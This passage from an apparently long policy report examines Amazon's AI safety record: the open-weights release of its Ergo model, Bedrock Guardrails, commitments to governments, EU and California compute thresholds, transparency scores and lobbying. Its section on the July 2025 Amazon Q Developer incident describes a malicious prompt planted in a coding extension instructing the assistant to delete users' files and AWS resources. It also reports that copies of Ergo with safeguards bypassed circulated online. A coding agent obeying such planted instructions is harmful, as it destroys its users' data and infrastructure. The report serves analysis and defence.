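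But a delay matters more for Ergo, because people had its weights from the first day. The Nova results cannot substitute for results on Ergo, because Ergo is far better than Nova at writing software and at long unsupervised tasks.

The case for releasing Premier relied on what Krishna and colleagues called a "mitigation stack" of refusal training, content filters and continuous monitoring. Only the refusal training is part of the model's weights. The filters and monitoring run on Amazon's servers, so someone who downloads Ergo does not get them.

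Bedrock Guardrails is a separate safeguard that customers can configure to check the prompts sent to a model and the answers it returns. It can block violent content, attempts to trick the model and topics the customer has ruled out, and it can mask personal data. In 2025, AWS added Automated Reasoning checks to catch answers that contradict a set of written rules.

For example, an employer's policy might give parental leave to staff who have worked there for at least 12 months. The service turns the policy into logical rules, which the employer reviews. If a chatbot tells an employee of six months that she qualifies, a language model translates that answer into logic, and a solver proves that it conflicts with the 12-month rule. The application can then correct or withhold the answer. AWS claims up to 99% accuracy for these checks, but the result can be wrong if the translation is wrong.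 The checks are designed to catch incorrect answers, so stopping correct but dangerous ones is left to the content filters.

People who run Ergo on their own machines can send its output through Guardrails too, but someone planning an attack has no reason to. If Amazon found that Ergo was helping attackers, it could tighten the filters on Bedrock or remove the model from it, but neither step would affect downloaded copies or those hosted by other companies.

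According to the German site KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo: Was die Lizenz erlaubt* (2026), the use policy in Ergo's licence prohibits fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. The policy requires human oversight and testing where Ergo informs decisions about credit, medicine, jobs or law. Amazon states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, so whoever builds such a product bears that risk.

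KIberblick reported that by 2 December, the day after the release, versions of Ergo with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Using them breaches the licence. The article does not give download numbers or describe what the altered versions will do, so the practical harm is unknown. But their appearance so soon after the release shows that the licence's prohibition achieves little by itself. Amazon can ask a website to remove a copy or take a known offender to court, but it cannot see what happens on a private server. And because the licence permits other modifications, Amazon would have to prove that someone had bypassed the safeguards on purpose.

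Still, there are good reasons to release a model this way. Amazon says customers asked for control over where their models run and the freedom to adapt them to their own data. Some European companies need control over location because AWS does not offer EU-only processing for Ergo. Requests from its European regions may go to data centres anywhere in the world. A company with its own copy of the model can keep confidential code on its own premises.

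Ergo is also an American alternative to Chinese open-weights models, though The Rundown AI reasonably warns that being American does not by itself guarantee security or uninterrupted access.

The best safety argument for the release is probably that Ergo may add little to what attackers already have. They can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with Ergo's 38. The hardware Ergo needs is also an obstacle, although a criminal group could rent it. Amazon could test whether Ergo makes any difference to an attacker by running an uplift study that gives one group Ergo and another group Kimi.

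### The Amazon Q Developer incident

The closest Amazon has come to a widely damaging AI failure was an attack on its coding assistant, which did not involve dangerous knowledge. The assistant, Amazon Q Developer, can run commands on a programmer's computer. In July 2025 an attacker added a malicious prompt to its extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The prompt instructed the assistant to return the computer "to a near-factory state" by deleting the user's files, and to delete the user's AWS resources.

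The extension's source code was public, and anyone could propose changes to it. AWS later explained that its automated build system used an access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker obtained the token and put the malicious code directly into the project on 13 July. Amazon's release process packaged it with the legitimate code, and on 17 July Amazon published the result as version 1.84.0 of the extension, which had nearly a million installations. That version stayed available for about a week.

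AWS said that a syntax error kept the malicious code from working and that no customer resources were affected. Some users reported that the code had run on their machines but done no damage. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that they had made the error deliberately and wanted to expose Amazon's poor security. Either way, customers escaped harm because the code was faulty, not because an Amazon safeguard stopped it. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released a clean version.

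Testing the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects such as weapons and hacking would have missed this. Deleting files and shutting down cloud servers are everyday programming tasks that a coding assistant has to know how to do. The danger came from the assistant's permission to act, combined with a release process that let a stranger write its instructions. A token with narrower permissions, a human review of the final package, or a rule that the assistant must ask before deleting anything could have stopped the attack.

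## What has Amazon promised governments, and what does it lobby for?

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred US police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition service, for a year, and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. In January 2024, a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that nothing in the inventory pointed to a breach of the moratorium, because the service does many things besides comparing faces.

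Amazon alone decided what that moratorium covered. Since 2023 it has also made promises to governments about its AI models, and those governments set the terms or at least asked the questions.

| Date | Promise | Main duty | What Amazon published in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights, label AI-generated media, report capabilities and limits | Service cards describing its models, and safety evaluations of two Nova models |
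| October 2023 | Policies for the UK AI Safety Summit | Explain how the company tests, secures and monitors its models, and when it would stop | A description of its practices, mostly for Titan |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Set risk thresholds and publish a safety framework | The Framework, in February 2025 |
| August 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Meet the AI Act's duties on transparency, copyright and, for the riskiest models, safety | A training-data summary for Nova 2 Lite, which the Act itself requires |

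In 2024 Amazon also joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon's *Our approach* says the company uses the Forum to advance safety research and shape technical standards. Members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but they do so privately, so outsiders cannot judge how much Amazon contributes.

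### Promises only partly kept

The White House asked companies to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run. Amazon has done this for two Nova models but apparently not yet for Ergo.

In 2023 the British government asked each company when it would consider it unsafe to continue developing or deploying a model. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives no such conditions. Amazon wrote that measuring capabilities was "an evolving science" and that its Titan models added no safety risk compared with internet access alone. It also wanted researchers to first agree on what a capability is and how it relates to risk. This was a reasonable answer for Amazon's models at the time, because Titan was weak, but the question also covered more capable future models. Amazon did not answer that part until it published the Framework 16 months later.

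Amazon also assured the British government that its developers follow "two-person rules", under which no engineer can add code until another has reviewed it. The attack on Amazon Q Developer in July 2025 still succeeded, so either the rule did not cover that public project or the access token let the attacker bypass it.

The Seoul commitments are stricter than the Framework on one point. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Amazon presents the Framework as consistent with Seoul, but promises in it only to withhold deployment. If Amazon kept a model whose risks it could not control for internal use, it could therefore comply with the Framework and still break its Seoul promise.

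### The accord Amazon did not sign

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four duties for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
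- Have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalizing self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws.

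Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*). Bezos is Amazon's founder and executive chair, but Jassy runs the company. A search found no public explanation from Amazon and no sign that it had joined by 5 December 2026.

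Signing the accord would have committed Amazon to more than its Framework does, because the Framework has no board committee or independent audit and its thresholds do not cover alignment. The six signatories had less to change because they already followed several of the practices, according to Deutscher (2026), *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. But the accord sets no penalties or timetable, so a company could have signed with little consequence. Microsoft's absence is further evidence that Amazon did not stay out because its safety policy was weak, since Microsoft's policy had all nine of the elements METR looked for. The way the accord was drafted may have mattered more. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a competitor, wrote the text and circulated it shortly before the lunch, which left lawyers little time to review it.

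Amazon had called for collective action only 12 days earlier. Its spokesperson said there would be risks unless the industry adopted rigorous testing and strong safeguards together, and expected companies to work with governments on suitable protections (IT之家, *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布*, 2026). *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026) described this as Amazon's first public comment on a dispute that had split the industry. Anthropic had called for slower development, with support from the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, while the chief executives of Nvidia and Meta wanted each company to assess and control its own risks. Amazon endorsed neither position in full, and because it did not sign, it is unclear what kind of joint action it would accept.

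### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act binds Amazon whether or not the company signs anything. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, makers have until August 2027 to publish the summary, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains.

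The Code of Practice adds detail to those duties. A company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, but otherwise must prove compliance another way. Amazon signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. For these, the Code asks companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Amazon's Framework has no threshold for manipulation or loss of control. Companies must also send the Commission's AI Office a safety report before release, use independent evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. Most of this material can stay confidential, so Amazon may have given the AI Office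 a fuller safety policy than the one it has published.

The training-data summary is easier for outsiders to check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for these summaries and grades them. In its original entry for Amazon Nova 2, the lab reported finding none.

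Amazon has since published one for Nova 2 Lite, in the model's service card. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) dates the latest version to 27 July 2026, nearly eight months after the model's release and six days before enforcement began. AIAL gave it 72% for transparency and 62% for usefulness, a C+ for each. Amazon did not list the large public datasets it used, and its general descriptions gave less detail than the official template encourages. The section on data processing, where a company should explain how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, scored 17% for completeness.

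Still, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gave Nova 2 Lite a higher usefulness grade than any model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta. The lab lists Nova 2 Sonic among 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it found none. Ergo was not yet on any of its lists in early December. Summaries can be hard to find even when they exist. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes some companies for putting them on obscure pages far from the model's other documents.

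A missing summary can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. Three percent of Amazon's 2024 sales of $638 billion is about $19 billion. The actual fine for one missing document would almost certainly be far smaller, but Amazon's voluntary promises carry no financial penalty.

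Ergo's open weights probably do not reduce these duties much. The Act exempts free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk from some documentation, but not from the training summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts users above a certain size, and Ergo's restricts larger hosting companies.

### Does Ergo cross the legal thresholds for computing power?

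The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Both laws use computing power as a rough substitute for capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model.

A common rule of thumb gives the amount for a language model:

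training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, with about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Ergo, only the 55 billion active parameters count, so each token takes about 6 × 55 billion, or 330 billion, operations. Dividing the legal thresholds by that number gives about 30 trillion tokens for the EU and 300 trillion for California.

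Judging by published figures for other models, Ergo could be on either side of the EU threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an earlier model in the Kimi series, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. Training Ergo on as much data as Kimi K2 would have taken about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold, while training it on as much as Qwen3 would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Initial training alone probably did not reach California's threshold, since that would have required more than eight times as much data as Qwen3.

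The true total is probably higher than this estimate. Both laws also count later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. That stage can take a lot of computation for a model built for long coding jobs. The formula also leaves out the extra computation needed to process long inputs, and Ergo can take in up to 1 million tokens at once, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026).

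Only Amazon can confirm whether Ergo is over the EU line, and a search found no published figure for the model's training compute or number of training tokens. If Ergo is over the line, Amazon must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Amazon could argue in its notification that Ergo does not pose systemic risks despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risks.

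The strictest rules in California's law apply to a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue once it has trained, or started to train, a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The company must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Amazon easily meets the revenue test, so whether these rules apply to it depends on its training compute, which it does not disclose. Even if Ergo is below the threshold, an unreleased model could be above it.

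### What Amazon discloses about its models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, Amazon scored 39 for Nova Premier. The average was about 40, and IBM scored 95.

Amazon scored worst on disclosing how it builds its models. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, it earned four of the first 25 indicators, which cover data and computing. It got credit for describing in general how it acquires data, why it makes synthetic data and how it processes data, and for saying that it trains on AWS. It did not name its web crawler, explain how website owners could opt out, or disclose the pay or location of the people who label its data. When Stanford asked how much data Amazon had used, Amazon instead gave the length of the prompts its models accept.

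Amazon answered the question about computing power with "We do not disclose compute values publicly." Stanford's example of a good answer cites guidance on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, to which Amazon belongs. Amazon therefore has a method endorsed by its own industry body, and a company that must check itself against legal thresholds has to do the calculation anyway. Amazon has a commercial reason for secrecy, because competitors could learn something from the result, but the harm from disclosure seems small for a model whose weights are already public.

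Amazon gives governments a more favourable account of what it discloses about training data. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), it answered yes when asked whether it provides information about the sources of its training data, and pointed to its service cards. That is true only in a broad sense, because Amazon names types of source, such as licensed and publicly available data, but few specific sources.

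Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* is even less specific. It closely follows the topics in AB 2013, a California law on training data that took effect in January 2026. One short statement covers everything from voice assistants to developer tools, so readers can't learn anything about a particular model from it. It gives the size of the training and testing data as "from thousands to trillions of data points".

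### Lobbying

Amazon spent around $20 million a year on federal lobbying from 2021 to 2024, according to the research group OpenSecrets, which compiled the totals from the company's filings. The filings list the subjects that lobbyists raised but don't divide the money among them, so the totals also cover subjects such as taxes, labour and delivery. In Brussels, Amazon declared about €7 million a year, according to a 2025 analysis of the EU's lobbying register by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence.

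Trade associations that Amazon belongs to make much of the argument against new AI rules. An association may take a position that some members dislike, so its statements are weaker evidence of Amazon's views than Amazon's own statements. They are still evidence, because Amazon helps pay for the associations' work and rarely objects in public.

**State AI laws.** In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pre-empt state AI laws by barring states from enforcing them for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. The chief executive of INCOMPAS, a trade association that counts Amazon as a member, publicly argued that the ban would help keep the United States ahead of China. Supporters also argued that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove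 the ban. Chamber of Progress, another group backed by Amazon, had earlier opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Amazon's own public statements are more cautious. In its September 2026 statement, Amazon did not say whether Congress or the states should write the protections it mentioned. Two months later, Garman urged companies to be bold in deploying AI, Moore reported.

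**The EU AI Act.** CCIA Europe, which represents Amazon and other large technology companies, asked EU leaders in June 2025 to pause the Act, arguing that companies could not prepare while important guidance was missing. It later called the Code of Practice a disproportionate burden, but Amazon signed the Code. AWS made a milder version of the same complaint through a survey it commissioned from the consultancy Strand Partners, in which 68% of the European businesses surveyed said they struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. This uncertainty is a reasonable argument for clearer guidance, but it does not show that the duties are too strict. The Commission did not pause the rules for general-purpose models.

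**Chip exports.** In January 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, opposed a Biden administration rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, warning that it would hand foreign markets to competitors. The rule would also have limited how much of their computing power American cloud companies could place abroad, which gave AWS a direct interest in stopping it. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

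Later that year, however, AWS officials privately told Senate staff that they supported a different restriction, the GAIN AI Act, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Microsoft backed it publicly, while Nvidia opposed it, arguing that it would limit competition. Congress left the measure out of the annual defence bill in December.

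Supporters of the bill cited national security and the needs of American buyers. Amazon also had a commercial reason to support it, because it buys many Nvidia chips and would have been among the first buyers served. Its two reported positions on exports look contradictory as security policy, but both would have made it easier for AWS to fill its data centres.

Jassy's warning to the government about Anthropic's models in June 2026 had a more immediate effect than any of these campaigns. AIChief's *Amazon CEO reportedly flagged Anthropic AI risks before crackdown*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon researchers had used Claude Fable 5 to extract information that could help with cyberattacks. The government then reportedly imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two models.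 A purely competitive motive is less likely because Amazon sells Claude and owns part of Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from the restrictions.
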